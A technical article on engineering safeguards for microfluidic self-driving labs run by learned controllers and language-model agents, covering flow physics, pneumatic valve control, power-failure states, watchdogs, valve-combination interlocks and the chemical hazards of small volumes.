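# Interlocks and Permissions for AI Agents that Run Microfluidic Self-Driving Labs

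## Microfluidic self-driving labs and the controllers that run them

A self-driving lab is a laboratory in which software chooses the next experiment, machines run it, and the result informs the next choice. A robot that repeats the same protocol overnight does not qualify. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, reserves the term for laboratories that join the choice of experiments and the interpretation of results in one closed loop, and traces the design to Eve, a drug-discovery robot of 2015. Some of these laboratories use microfluidic hardware, in which pumps, valves and sensors move microlitres of liquid through narrow channels. (A drop from an eye dropper holds about fifty microlitres.)

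The software that chooses the experiments has usually been a statistical program with a narrow task, but language-model agents now operate laboratory equipment too. These agents plan, issue commands through software tools, read the results and continue. King recounts that an early one, Coscientist, was already designing chemistry experiments and running them on automated equipment in 2023. Engineers restrict both kinds of controller mainly through interlocks and permissions. An interlock prevents or stops an action when a stated condition is not met, whatever the controller commands. A permission specifies which actions an agent may take, on what, how often and on whose authority.

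### Liquids in small channels

A microfluidic chip is a device, often a slab of glass or clear silicone rubber, that moves and mixes liquids in channels about as wide as a hair. Liquid behaves differently at that size. Whether a flow runs smoothly or breaks into eddies depends on the balance between the liquid's inertia and its viscosity, which engineers express as the Reynolds number:

Re = ρvL/μ

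Here ρ is the density of the liquid, v its speed, L the width of the channel and μ the viscosity. Water moving at a millimetre per second through a channel 100 micrometres wide has a Reynolds number of about 0.1, whereas flow in a pipe becomes turbulent at around 2,000. Flow on a chip is therefore laminar, which means the liquid moves in parallel layers. Two streams that meet run side by side and mix only by diffusion.

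Diffusion time grows with the square of distance. A small dissolved molecule needs roughly five seconds to diffuse across a channel of water 100 micrometres wide, and more than half a day to cross a centimetre. Heat follows the same rule but spreads more than a hundred times faster, so it crosses the channel in a few hundredths of a second. The walls also carry heat away quickly because their area is large compared with the volume they enclose. Damir, Delgado-Licona and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous microfluidic labs*, base much of their case for these devices on this predictability. They add that liquid further down a flowing reactor has reacted for longer, so sensors along the channel can follow a reaction without stopping it. Because heat moves so quickly, a wrong heater setting also affects the liquid within a fraction of a second.

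Microfluidic hardware comes in two forms. A fully integrated chip, or micro total analysis system, carries out sample preparation, reaction and detection on a single device. A modular system connects separate units with tubing, so that one unit meters and mixes, another holds the reaction and another measures the product. In Damir and colleagues' comparison, integrated chips give more reproducible results, but a new kind of experiment may need a substantial redesign, and one failed part can mean replacing the whole device. The operator of a modular system can swap out the failed unit, but results vary with how well someone assembled the system. This difference matters considerably in a lab that runs unattended, because a command that ruins one channel may end the campaign on an integrated chip. On a modular system, the same mistake might require only an afternoon's repair and some new tubing.

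Damir and colleagues note that most self-driving labs still work in batches at ordinary laboratory scale, using a robot to fill vials or well plates. Much of what is known about agents and instruments therefore comes from these labs rather than microfluidic ones.

### Once round the loop

*AlphaFlow* (Volk, Epps and colleagues, 2023) described a modular system that ran the whole experimental loop without a person. Its task was to grow shells of cadmium sulfide on quantum dots, semiconductor crystals a few nanometres across whose colour depends on their size. Chemists grow such shells layer by layer, adding reagents in a set order with washes in between. The conventional cycle takes seven injections.

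AlphaFlow did the chemistry inside a single droplet of about 10 microlitres, in tubing rather than on a chip. At each step the software picked one of four liquids: a sulfide solution, a cadmium solution, a stabilising agent or a wash. Infrared sensors along the tube located the droplet, valves steered it to the right junction, and a syringe pump injected the dose. The droplet then rocked back and forth to mix, and an optical instrument recorded its spectrum at the end of every pass. After a wash, a timed burst of gas separated the used washing liquid from the droplet. The software used the spectra to measure the position of the main absorption peak (a sign of shell growth), the sharpness of that peak (a sign of how uniform the particles were) and the brightness of the particles' glow. It combined these into a single score, the reward. It then retrained its model on the new data, predicted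 the reward for every possible sequence of the next four injections, and chose the first injection of the most promising sequence.

After 920 injections across 140 droplets, the system settled on a repeating cycle of five injections. Over six cycles, this recipe shifted the absorption peak 26 nanometres further than the conventional one and made the dots glow 450 per cent more strongly. Some of this advantage arose because the starting dots were weeks old. With freshly diluted dots, growth did not stall under either recipe, though the new one still produced a brighter glow.

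Volk and colleagues had the system begin learning by trying every possible combination of three opening injections. Of these, 45 per cent ended in what they call a terminal condition, such as too little droplet left to work with or no measurable particles in it. The system then sent the droplet to waste and made another. This much trial and error is practical because each failure uses only a few microlitres. However, the stopping criteria all concern the droplet and its data, and none covers damage to the equipment or danger to a person.

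Damir and colleagues credit AlphaFlow with exploring over 9,000 distinct reaction conditions on less than 30 microlitres of each reagent, but that volume cannot be the total for a campaign. In the original account, about 700 injections yielded more than 9,000 data points because AlphaFlow measured the same droplets repeatedly, once per pass. Each injection used between 1 and 10 microlitres, so 700 of them drew at least 700 microlitres from the four bottles. Thirty microlitres per reagent is closer to what one droplet takes in over its twenty injections.

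### Three kinds of learned controller

AlphaFlow's learning software could command an injection of sulfide, but the valves were turned by routines that people had written and tested. Those routines handled details that were not built into the learning software. For instance, if a selector valve turns while the pressures on either side of it differ, the droplet shoots upstream and breaks apart, so the hardware includes an extra valve to correct the pressure, and the switching routine follows a specific order. A learned controller is any component trained on data that chooses actions for the hardware. For safety, it is useful to classify these controllers by what they can command.

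An optimiser chooses numbers within a fixed procedure, such as a temperature, a flow rate or a ratio of two reagents. The most common type today is probably Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to give every untried setting a predicted value μ and an uncertainty σ. The program then combines these into a score and runs the setting with the highest one. In the version that Volk and colleagues used as a comparison, the score was μ + σ/√2. The second term favours settings about which the model is unsure, but a person has set the range of every variable beforehand, so the worst the optimiser can do is choose a bad combination within those ranges. The Artificial Chemist, a microfluidic reactor for quantum dots that *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) lists among its examples of closed-loop labs, is controlled by an optimiser.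 The older search methods that flow chemists used before Bayesian ones became popular are also optimisers, and several of them appear in *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Self-Optimization of Flow Chemistry*.

A reinforcement learner chooses a step, observes the new state and the reward, and learns which actions lead to reward later as well as immediately. AlphaFlow used one to search for a sequence of injections. With four liquids and twenty injections there are 4²⁰ possible sequences, about a trillion, which is too many for people to vet one by one, though they can still vet each of the four actions. The same software later ran a second campaign in which the order of injections was fixed. It chose only the volume (1 to 10 microlitres) and the reaction time (40 to 400 seconds) at each of the twenty steps, so although it was still a reinforcement learner, it had only the authority of an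 optimiser.

There are good reasons to give the controller the wider choice. When Volk and colleagues compared methods on a simulation of their reactor, Bayesian optimisation found no set of twenty workable injections in 100 experiments, while the reinforcement learner found one after four. They acknowledge that the comparison may have favoured the reinforcement learner, because the simulation was trained on data that the learner had gathered.

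An agent can write new procedures. If it has access to the devices' own commands, these can include sequences that no engineer foresaw, such as one that skips the pressure correction before a valve turns. Because the agent can write code, no list of its possible actions exists in advance. The physical constraints of the plumbing still apply. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) states that language models bring flexible interfaces and planning to automated laboratories but "inherit rather than replace" the existing engineering requirements.

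Most microfluidic self-driving labs use optimisers or reinforcement learners. *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes the decision-making layer of self-driving labs in general as "typically a black-box optimizer". The lab it presents is an exception, but it deposits thin films. Learned components on integrated chips also tend to have narrow functions. *Topology-based coordination control for multi-droplet tasks in autonomous digital microfluidics* (2026) describes a system with no language model, in which a trained image model tracks droplets on a chip and a feedback controller uses its output to reroute them around obstacles.

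Researchers in microfluidics have mostly used language models for design and analysis, not to control pumps. Nguyen, Tong and Dinh (2025), in *DropMicroFluidAgents (DMFAs)*, built agents that answer questions about droplet devices and help to design them. Nguyen, Shakil and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Agents Enable Autonomous Design and Image Analysis*, used models to write drawing scripts for arrays of microscopic wells and then to classify photographs of the finished wells. *Automated Generation of Microfluidic Netlists using Large Language Models* (2026) describes using models to turn a plain-language request into a list of a chip's parts and connections, with an average syntactic accuracy of 88 per cent. An error in any of these systems can waste a chip, but their output still has to go through a person before it can affect a running experiment.

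In *Agentic Language-to-Objective Synthesis for Optofluidic Assembly*, Saraev, Erben and colleagues (2026) used a laser to create tiny currents that push particles around in a liquid-filled chamber. When a user asks for a square, a language model writes a mathematical function that scores how square an arrangement is. A conventional solver then works out where the laser should scan, within limits such as keep-out regions and a minimum spacing between the flows. In an experiment, the particles formed a square and re-formed it after a disturbance. Although the model writes code, it controls only the goal and doesn't operate the laser.

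The other project gave the model much more to work with. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) connected an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to RoboChem-Flex, a modular platform for light-driven chemistry. They gave the agent photographs, the paper describing the platform and the low-level commands for its devices. In about 90 minutes, the agent built a virtual copy of the apparatus and a model of its 28 fluid channels, which it then refined in physical trials. In twelve test runs of five to ten minutes each, with plain solvent and the lamp off, the calibrated channel model predicted when liquid would pass the sensors to within 1.4 seconds. The agent then combined its procedures into a ten-run campaign of real photochemistry.

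This is the closest published example of an agent running a microfluidic self-driving lab, but the platform pushes hundreds of microlitres through tubing, much more than a chip holds, and experts supervised the work. An operator had to help because the cameras could not show how deep a sampling needle should go. Elsewhere in the same project, some devices failed without returning an error, so the agent could not tell success from failure.

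More such attempts are likely, because agents can reduce the number of experiments needed. *Agentic Systems for Sample-Efficient Drug Formulation Design*, by Craig, Bannigan and colleagues, reports an agent that matched Bayesian optimisation with a quarter as many experiments. The agent worked in a miniaturised laboratory that they do not describe as microfluidic.

### A common interface for agents

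A mundane obstacle to putting agents in charge of flow equipment has been getting the instruments to communicate. Pumps and spectrometers rarely use the same protocol, and Damir and colleagues write that laboratories often resort to custom scripts or reverse-engineer the manufacturer's protocol to synchronise them. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a specification intended to remove that obstacle. It grew out of a collaboration with the Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute, and works with any device that has a programmable interface.

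Its central component is a standardised driver, the software layer that turns a general command into a device's own instructions. The driver reduces every instrument to a few basic operations, chiefly "read" (get the temperature) and "write" (set the temperature), and announces the device on the network in a common format so that agents can find it. A read is usually harmless, but a write changes a physical condition, which on a microfluidic rig could be the pressure behind a closed valve.

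An agent cannot learn from commands alone that a robot arm is heavy or that a seal leaks when warm. The driver has tags in which the user records such facts in ordinary language, either directly or by answering an agent's questions. The driver uses the tags to generate a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and what safety limits "will be enforced". Anthropic's announcement does not specify what enforces these limits. It might be the driver or the device's own electronics, or the limits might hold only if the agent reads the file and follows it. These protections are very different, but the file would look the same in each case. A limit that comes from a user's remark could also be wrong or missing if the user misremembers or forgets something.

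An agent can control the hardware through the Model Context Protocol (a standard way for language models to call outside tools), the command line, or code files, in which the agent chains driver commands from one or more devices into a program that runs without further reasoning. The code file option exists because language models are slow. In one test, Claude repeatedly nudged a laser and watched the beam through a camera until it could write a script that aligned the laser in a single command. Bai and colleagues independently developed the same approach. Their agent reasoned too slowly for a chemical workflow, so it turned successful trials into scripts that call it back only when conditions differ from those the scripts were written for.

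So the agent may not be monitoring the system when liquid is moving fastest. During those seconds, its judgement can help only through the instructions it wrote beforehand. The early partners that Anthropic names work with liquid handlers, robot arms, microscopes and lasers, and none of the projects it describes involves a microfluidic chip. The same read and write commands would also suit a pressure controller or a valve driver. However capable the model is, whoever connects one will have to decide which conditions must hold even when the controller is wrong.

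## How pumps, valves and sensors on a chip are controlled

A command to close a valve passes through several devices before the liquid stops moving. Each device can fail, and an engineer could put a limit at each one. The last device is often a membrane valve on the chip, in which air pressure in a control channel bends a soft wall and closes a liquid channel. These chips have one layer of channels for liquids and another for control lines, and a valve forms where a control channel of the right size and shape crosses a liquid channel. *Recent Advances in MEMS Actuators for Microfluidic Applications* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reviews pumps and valves that instead work by electric charge, heat or piezoelectric crystals. The heat-driven ones respond in milliseconds to seconds and can warm the liquid next to them.

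### From a line of Python to a closed channel

Brower, Puccinelli and colleagues (2017), in *An Open-Source, Programmable Pneumatic Setup for Operation and Automated Control*, published plans for a platform with 48 control lines and 18 liquid lines. They tested it on a chip that measures how strongly proteins bind to DNA. Partway through the test, the script closes a "button" valve over a small circle of treated glass, so that the next solution coats everything except the circle. That command takes the following route:

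1. The script, written in Python, sends a message over an Ethernet cable, giving the number of an output and its new value. The message uses Modbus, a protocol common in factories.
2. A WAGO controller, which is a programmable industrial computer, receives the message and switches that output between 0 and 24 volts.
3. The output feeds a solenoid valve, in which an electromagnet moves a small plunger. The solenoid connects the control line either to compressed air or to the atmosphere, and takes about 4 milliseconds to switch.
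4. The compressed air presses on water in a small reservoir, and the water carries the pressure down a thin tube to the chip. (Air in the tube would make the valves close at uneven times and could cause bubbles in the liquid channel.)
5. On the chip, the pressure bends the membrane until it blocks the channel.

From the electrical signal to the closed channel, this takes 7 to 20 milliseconds, depending on the shape of the valve and the chip.

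White and Streets (2017), in *Controller for microfluidic large-scale integration*, built KATARA, a cheaper version of the electronics that costs about $200 and replaces the industrial computer with an Arduino, a hobbyist's microcontroller board. An Arduino's pins supply too little power for a solenoid, so each pin turns on a transistor that lets current from a 24-volt supply flow through the solenoid. KATARA has 70 of these circuits, although Python programs can use only 68 because the Arduino needs two pins to communicate with the computer.

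When the transistor turns off, the solenoid's coil keeps driving current for a moment and the voltage spikes. A diode keeps the spike below the transistor's 50-volt limit. The circuit settles in under 3 milliseconds, but the solenoid takes 10 milliseconds to release, according to its manufacturer, and the tubing and membrane add more delay. White and Streets ran two of the ten transistor arrays for a week and found almost no change in how they switched.

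Neither design measures whether the valves respond to commands. The parts list for Brower and colleagues' platform includes output modules but no input modules, so the controller cannot detect whether a solenoid moved or a membrane sealed. *Geppetto Microfluidic Pneumatic Controller*, the guide to the platform's software, describes a "Read Valve States" button, but with this hardware it can only return the outputs the controller last set. If a tube has come loose, the screen will still show the valve as closed, and an agent that checked its work with a read command would get the same wrong answer. In the protein experiment, a button valve that stayed open would let the blocking solution cover the circle, and the researchers would probably find out only at the end, when the fluorescent test protein failed to stick.

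Laboratories still build systems this way. In December 2019, WAGO withdrew the controller model that Brower and colleagues used, according to the data sheet *750-881* (2021), but *Common Food-Wrap Film as a Cost-Effective and Readily Available Alternative* (2025) describes a similar arrangement with another WAGO controller.

### Pumps and multiplexers made of valves

Three membrane valves in a row make a peristaltic pump, which moves liquid by squeezing the channel in sequence. If 1 stands for a closed valve and 0 for an open one, a common cycle is:

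101 → 100 → 110 → 010 → 011 → 001 → 101

At the start, the outer valves trap a little liquid under the middle one. The right-hand valve opens, and the middle one closes and pushes the liquid out to the right. The left-hand valve then opens to let in more. Running the cycle in reverse pumps liquid the other way. At least one valve is closed at every step, so liquid cannot run straight through. The combination 000, with all the valves open, is not part of the cycle, but a script can still command it, and any pressure on the liquid would then push it freely down the channel.

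A chip with hundreds of channels cannot have a separate air line for each, so designers use a multiplexer. They number the channels in binary and give each digit two control lines. One line closes every channel with a 0 in that position, and the other closes every channel with a 1. N channels therefore need 2·log₂(N) lines, so eight channels need six lines and 1,024 need twenty. To open channel 5 (101 in binary) on an eight-channel chip, the controller closes the channels with a 0 in the first position, those with a 1 in the second and those with a 0 in the third, which leaves only channel 5 open.

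Using fewer lines makes each one more important, because every line in the larger multiplexer acts on 512 channels. If one line never pressurises, half of the addresses open two channels instead of one, and if it never vents, half of the channels cannot open. If someone swaps the two tubes of a pair, every address opens the wrong channel. Venting all twenty lines opens all 1,024 channels at once, and the Geppetto software has a "Depressurize All" button that would do this.

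*Scalable design of fluidic DEMUX/MUX* (Jeong, Paik and Kim, 2026) reduces the number of lines further, though in soft robots rather than chips. Its valves close at different pressures, so one line can carry several signals. With four pressure levels, eight lines can address 8,092 outputs, compared with 16 in the paired binary design. However, if the supply pressure sagged from one level to the next, it would select a different output.

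### Imposed flow and imposed pressure

The liquid itself needs a pump or a pressure source, and the choice affects what a mistake can do. For smooth flow in a channel, pressure and flow follow a rule much like Ohm's law:

ΔP = Q × R

Here ΔP is the pressure difference along the channel, Q is the flow rate and R is the channel's resistance, which depends strongly on its width. Jeong and colleagues note that doubling the radius of a round channel lets through sixteen times as much liquid at the same pressure. A deposit that halves the radius therefore increases the resistance of that stretch sixteenfold.

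A syringe pump fixes the flow rate, Q. Its motor pushes the plunger at a set speed, so if the resistance rises, the pressure rises until the liquid gets through, something breaks or the motor stalls. A pressure source fixes the pressure difference, ΔP. If the resistance rises, the flow falls, and a complete blockage stops it, but the pressure on the chip cannot exceed the supply pressure. This is a significant advantage in an unattended lab. Brower and colleagues chose a pressure source for a related reason. With a syringe pump, the pressure in the liquid channels is unknown, so it is hard to be sure that the control pressure will close the valves, and the layers of the chip may peel apart.

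*Open-source pneumatic pressure pump for drop-based microfluidic flow controls* adds that syringe pumps respond more slowly to a new setting and have larger fluctuations in flow. It also describes a simple alternative, a raised reservoir in which gravity supplies the pressure, though the usable range is narrower. Syringe pumps are attractive mainly because they deliver a known volume, which is useful when each dose is part of the experiment, as in AlphaFlow.

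In an electronic pressure source, a sensor measures the pressure at the outlet, and a controller adjusts a valve until the reading matches the setting. *Low-Cost, Open-Source, High-Precision Pressure Controller for Multi-Channel Microfluidics* (Ernits, Reinsalu and colleagues, 2025) describes one with piezoelectric valves. For requested pressures between −380 and 380 millibars, the measured output was within 0.7 per cent of the value the device reported. This accuracy applies at the outlet, not inside the chip. If a channel clogs, the outlet pressure stays correct while the flow drops to zero.

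The most informative sensor measures the quantity that the pump does not fix, which is flow for a pressure source and pressure for a syringe pump. *Open-source lab hardware* (Kehl, Cretu and Willis, 2021) describes a platform that can use both types of sensor. It controls 32 solenoid valves and has two pressure sensors, along with connections for a flow sensor and a bubble detector. Even with both types of sensor, zero flow could mean a blockage or a valve that is supposed to be closed, so the software has to compare the reading with its own commands.

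Some systems switch valves on a timer, without detecting where the droplets are. *Microfluidic Droplet-Storage Array* bases its valve timing on measured droplet travel times and suggests that video could provide feedback instead. Without feedback, a late droplet will reach a valve that has already switched.

### What happens when the power fails

The membrane valves described so far are normally open, so liquid can pass until air pressure closes them. Others are normally closed and need a vacuum to lift the membrane. The solenoid also has a resting position, which it returns to when the current stops. The valve type and the solenoid's resting position together determine what the chip does in a power cut.

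| Membrane valve | Solenoid at rest | Electricity fails, air or vacuum continues | Air or vacuum fails too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally open | Connects the line to pressure | Closed | Open |
| Normally open | Vents the line | Open | Open |
| Normally closed | Connects the line to vacuum | Open | Closed |
| Normally closed | Vents the line | Closed | Closed |

Brower and colleagues use the combination in the first row. White and Streets probably use the second, since they describe solenoids that open when energised and close when the current stops. If a user connects these to compressed air in the usual way, a power cut vents the control lines and opens every membrane valve on the chip. The same power cut could therefore have opposite effects in two laboratories running the same chip with the same script.

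The first row can also be confusing to program. In *Microfluidic chip for precise trapping of single cells and temporal analysis*, which uses the same kind of solenoid, a command of 0 pressurises the line and closes the channel. Brower and colleagues themselves describe the reverse at one point, writing that a solenoid pressurises its line "when actuated". *Microfluidics control system // ESP32 code*, a program for another microcontroller, has the user declare which valves are normally open and which are normally closed. A wrong entry could cause a command to close a valve to open it instead.

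The air supply also affects how the chip behaves in a power cut. A gas cylinder keeps its pressure, but an electric compressor stops, and the pressure that holds the valves shut eventually leaks away. The same compressor often drives the liquids, so whether anything flows depends on whether the valve pressure or the liquid-driving pressure falls first.

Normally closed valves only partly avoid this problem. Li and Dong (2024), in *A Robust Normally Closed Pneumatic Valve for Integrated Microfluidic Flow Control*, tested a common design in which a raised rim presses against the membrane. None of the valves stayed shut at a water pressure of about 2 kilopascals, which they chose to imitate a gentle bump. Stretching the membrane during assembly solved this in most cases. With the smallest stretch, one valve in three still leaked, although a simulation had predicted that the membrane would press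 on the rim with about 12 kilopascals. Li and Dong tested nothing above 2 kilopascals, whereas Brower and colleagues' gauges cover liquid pressures up to 20 psi, or about 138 kilopascals. A lab that relies on normally closed valves should therefore test them at its own working pressure.

Brower and colleagues write that their valves return to a safe closed position after a power interruption or a software crash. The design does close the valves when power is lost, at least while the air supply lasts. But they appear to be wrong about crashes, because a crashed script doesn't turn off the power or the controller's outputs. The Geppetto guide recommends using "Read Valve States" after a crash, which makes sense only if the valves have kept their positions.

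A watchdog, a timer that acts when messages stop arriving, could solve this. WAGO controllers have two easily confused kinds. The connection watchdog only closes an idle network link, according to the manual for WAGO's *750-8207 PFC200 CS 2ETH RS 3G* (2017). Brower and colleagues switched theirs off, and Rafael Gómez-Sjöberg tells users to do the same in the building guide *wago controller*, because it disconnects the computer after a short period of inactivity. The other, the Modbus watchdog, can set every output to zero when messages stop. It is off by default, according to the manual for a closely related model, WAGO's *750-882 Media Redundancy ETHERNET Programmable Fieldbus Controller*.

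With Brower and colleagues' solenoids, zero volts closes every membrane valve, so this second watchdog would provide the protection they describe. The script would have to send a message at regular intervals, even during a long incubation, or the timer would close the valves mid-experiment.

Closing every valve can also be the wrong choice, because a closed waste valve traps any gas the reaction gives off, and a syringe pump with its own battery keeps pushing against closed valves. On many chips, it would be better for the reagent valves to rest closed and the waste valve to rest open. Brower and colleagues mount their solenoids in blocks of eight identical units, so their platform would need different parts or plumbing to do this.

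### The limits these systems already have

The most useful limit in Brower and colleagues' platform is mechanical. A person sets the air pressure by turning a regulator, and no script can change it. Chips with the control layer on top generally need 15 to 20 psi to close their valves, and chips with it underneath can take 40 psi or more. The regulators for the control lines go up to 60 psi, though, and the compressed air arrives at 50 to 80 psi. A person could therefore set the pressure too high, and a regulator that jammed open would expose the chip to the full supply.

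A relief valve, which vents a line above a set pressure, would protect against that, but Brower and colleagues' parts list does not include a separate one. Electronic pressure controllers can have a maximum setting in their firmware, the program stored on the device. Unlike a hand-turned regulator, however, they also let software change the pressure. Users may be able to change the firmware as well. Ernits and colleagues, for example, describe the ability to modify almost every aspect of their controller as an advantage.

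The final limit on pressure is the bond between the chip's layers. It limits pressure only by failing, which makes the chip unusable, so it should not count as a safeguard.

Each of these limits applies to a single quantity, such as a pressure or a voltage, and none restricts which valves may be open together. The Geppetto configuration file gives each valve a number, an initial state and a position for its on-screen button, but it has no field for a rule about two valves. White and Streets present the ability to run valves in "any arbitrary automated sequence" as a feature of KATARA and describe no check on combinations. Omitting such a check is reasonable when the person writing the script also designed the chip, but an agent that has only a list of valve numbers cannot determine which combinations are dangerous.

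### Two reagents, a wash and a waste line

Suppose that pressure sources drive reagent A, reagent B and a washing liquid into a reaction channel, each through its own valve, and that a fourth valve leads to waste. The protocol delivers one reagent at a time with a wash in between, as in AlphaFlow's layer-by-layer chemistry. Each valve can be open or closed, so 2⁴ = 16 combinations need a rule.

| Inlets open | Waste open | Waste closed |
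|---|---|---|
| None | Allowed: the channel can drain | Allowed: the liquid stays in place |
| A | Allowed: A fills the channel | Forbidden: A has no way out |
| B | Allowed: B fills the channel | Forbidden: B has no way out |
| Wash | Allowed: the wash rinses the channel | Forbidden: the wash has no way out |
| A and B | Forbidden: the reagents mix at an unplanned ratio | Forbidden: one reagent flows into the other's bottle |
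| A and wash | Forbidden: the wash dilutes A | Forbidden: A enters the wash bottle, or the reverse |
| B and wash | Forbidden: the wash dilutes B | Forbidden: B enters the wash bottle, or the reverse |
| A, B and wash | Forbidden: all three mix | Forbidden: the liquid at the highest pressure enters the other two bottles |

Two rules exclude the eleven forbidden combinations out of sixteen. At most one inlet may be open, and an inlet may be open only if the waste valve is open too. The second rule is essential with a syringe pump but stricter than necessary with a pressure source, where the pressure would stop rising at the supply pressure.

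Mistakes are easy to make here. While A is flowing to waste, closing A is safe, but opening B, opening the wash or closing the waste valve leads to a forbidden combination. The same pattern holds while B or the wash is flowing. With everything closed, the waste valve must open before any inlet. Any of the four valves can change safely only when the waste valve alone is open, so a correct script returns to that state between steps.

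A script that switches from A to B should close A, wait at least 20 milliseconds for the membrane to seal, and then open B.

The software's master buttons don't enforce these rules. "Pressurize All" closes all four valves, which is safe. "Depressurize All" opens all four, which is the last forbidden combination in the "waste open" column. The example configuration in the Geppetto guide starts its valves depressurised, so a user who copied those settings for this chip would open all four valves by pressing "Initialize Valve States".

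According to WAGO's 2018 data sheet, the 750-881 controller can run its own programs, so it could check for this by comparing each request with the table before switching an output. Brower and colleagues' design uses it only to relay commands. The check would work only if the script could not write to the outputs directly. On the related 750-882, the physical outputs and the variables that a program reads have separate addresses, and a careless setup could let the script write to both.

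### Building the rule into the plumbing

The rule can also be built into the chip using pneumatic logic, in which air channels and membrane valves do the job of transistors. *Phase-Optimized Peristaltic Pumping by Integrated Microfluidic Logic* (Werner, Lam and Hui, 2022) describes logic that uses vacuum as its signal and has normally closed valves. In its basic part, an inverter, a narrow channel always connects the output to the vacuum supply, and a valve can connect the output to the atmosphere. Vacuum at the input opens the valve, and air enters faster than the narrow channel can remove it, so the output loses its vacuum. Without vacuum at the input, the valve stays shut and the output regains its vacuum.

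A ring with an odd number of inverters never settles, because each inverter keeps reversing the next. A ring of three steps through six states in turn, which is enough to run a three-valve pump. Werner and colleagues used such a ring to drive four pumps that made droplets. The chip made 465 droplets in about three minutes without electricity, powered only by the vacuum in a locked 60-millilitre syringe.

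In earlier versions, all the valves of a pump could be open at once, a forbidden combination that let liquid flow backwards. Enlarging some of the air channels fixed this by delaying the signal, so that each valve closed before the next one opened. This delay comes from the shape of the chip, so no software command can override it.

The same parts could enforce the rules in the example. Placing several valves side by side in an inverter gives a NOR gate, whose output has vacuum only if none of its inputs does. The valve for reagent A would take its vacuum from a gate with four inputs: "A not requested", "B requested", "wash requested" and "waste not requested". If a script requested A and B together, neither would open. If the vacuum failed, all the valves would close. Protecting the original four valves would take sixteen more: twelve in the gates for the three inlets and one in each of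 four inverters.

This would be a physical barrier, but it would be difficult to build. Werner and colleagues tried more than thirty designs before their pumps worked properly, because airflow in small networks is hard to predict. The gates would also need a delay like theirs, because A's membrane might still be closing as B's began to open. The gates would respond to the request for the waste valve, not to the flow through it, so they would not detect a clogged outlet. Researchers who wanted to run a different protocol would need a new chip.

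A multiplexer could enforce the first rule more cheaply. The three inlets and a sealed dummy channel would have the addresses 00, 01, 10 and 11. Each digit needs a pair of control lines, and a single solenoid with two outlets can supply both because it always pressurises one and vents the other. Two solenoids then select exactly one of the four channels, whatever the script commands, except for a few milliseconds during a change. The designer could satisfy the second rule by leaving out the waste valve, but the chip could then no longer seal liquid in place. If the compressed air supply fails, however, all the inlets open at once.

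## What can go wrong when the volumes are small

The two valve rules keep reagents A and B apart on the chip and stop liquid from pushing against a closed outlet, but the reagents can still mix in the waste bottle because both leave through the same valve. Whether that is a problem depends on the chemistry and on what the laboratory wants to prevent. Five kinds of loss call for different safeguards.

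| Loss | Example | Does stopping everything help? |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | Solvent from a leak catches fire | Usually, though a hot reaction may still need its coolant |
| Damaged equipment | Pressure splits the layers of a chip | Yes, if the stop comes in time |
| Lost sample | Cells on the chip run out of fresh medium | No, stopping the flow can cause this loss |
| Invalid data | A film on a sensor window dims its signal | It saves reagents, but the false values are already in the model |
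| Harmful product made on purpose | The lab makes a poison that a user has requested | Yes, but there is no fault to trigger a stop |

When someone makes a poison on purpose, the pumps, pressures and sensors all behave normally, so a safeguard against this has to examine the request and the chemistry, not the equipment. Small volumes also affect the five losses unequally. They make some injuries less likely but invalid data more likely, because a speck of solid that would not matter in a flask can block a channel.

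### Heat and material inside the channel

In a comparison of microfluidic and batch labs, Damir and colleagues write that "small internal volumes reduce hazards", which is largely right for the liquid in the channel. *Safety assessment in development and operation of modular continuous-flow processes* (Kockmann, Thenée and colleagues, 2017) illustrates overheating with a reaction that releases 200 kilojoules per mole at a concentration of half a mole per litre. A litre of that mixture can release 100,000 joules, while ten microlitres, about the size of an AlphaFlow droplet, can release one joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple one metre.

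The channel's rapid heat loss also helps prevent runaway reactions. A reaction speeds up as it warms, so its heat output climbs steeply with temperature, while heat loss through the walls rises only in proportion to the temperature difference across them. The reaction runs away if heat output exceeds heat loss, and faster heat loss raises the temperature at which this happens. The walls can also stop explosions that spread through radicals, which are short-lived reactive fragments that are destroyed when they hit a surface. Kockmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Veser in which hydrogen became explosive at 420 °C in a reactor a metre wide, but only at 750 °C in one a millimetre wide.

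This protection has limits. In a simulation that Kockmann and colleagues reproduce, raising the inlet concentration from 0.3 to 0.7 moles per litre barely warmed the reactor, but raising it further to 0.9 increased the temperature by about 70 degrees, probably enough to boil the solvent. Klais and colleagues, in *Guidance on safety / health for process intensification including MS design*, calculate that the best reaction conditions are very close to those at which a reaction can run away. In a self-driving lab, an optimiser instructed to raise output will therefore tend to search near runaway conditions, and its instructions give it no reason to slow down there unless someone has included one.

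### Everything outside the channel

Even when a chip holds little material, an explosion can travel through its feed tubing to a reagent bottle that holds far more. A mixture of ethene and oxygen can carry an explosion along any channel wider than about 0.1 millimetres, according to Kockmann and colleagues, and the tubing that feeds a chip is usually wider than that. They recommend check valves, which let liquid through in only one direction, and a stream of diluting gas or liquid to smother the reaction.

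Even a pump running at 1 microlitre per second adds 86 millilitres a day to the waste bottle, or about 600 a week. If the liquid passes through the reactor too quickly, some of it leaves unreacted and may react in the bottle. With the mixture above, a week's unreacted waste could release 60,000 joules in a container with much less wall area for its volume to carry the heat away. Kockmann and colleagues suggest putting a temperature sensor wherever unreacted material can collect, and warn that separation steps often need more care than the reaction itself.

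The hazards from gas supplies, heaters and lasers do not shrink with the channel. A full 50-litre cylinder at 200 bar can release about 10 cubic metres of gas into a room. A 10-watt heater that sticks on delivers a joule every tenth of a second, as much as the droplet could release in total. A laser strong enough to injure an eye can do so before the person blinks. Small volumes can reduce the danger from toxic gases, because flow chemists often make them inside the reactor and use them up at once, so little is present at any moment. But most people cannot smell phosgene, one of these gases, until it reaches four times the exposure limit, so a lab that makes it needs a leak sensor.

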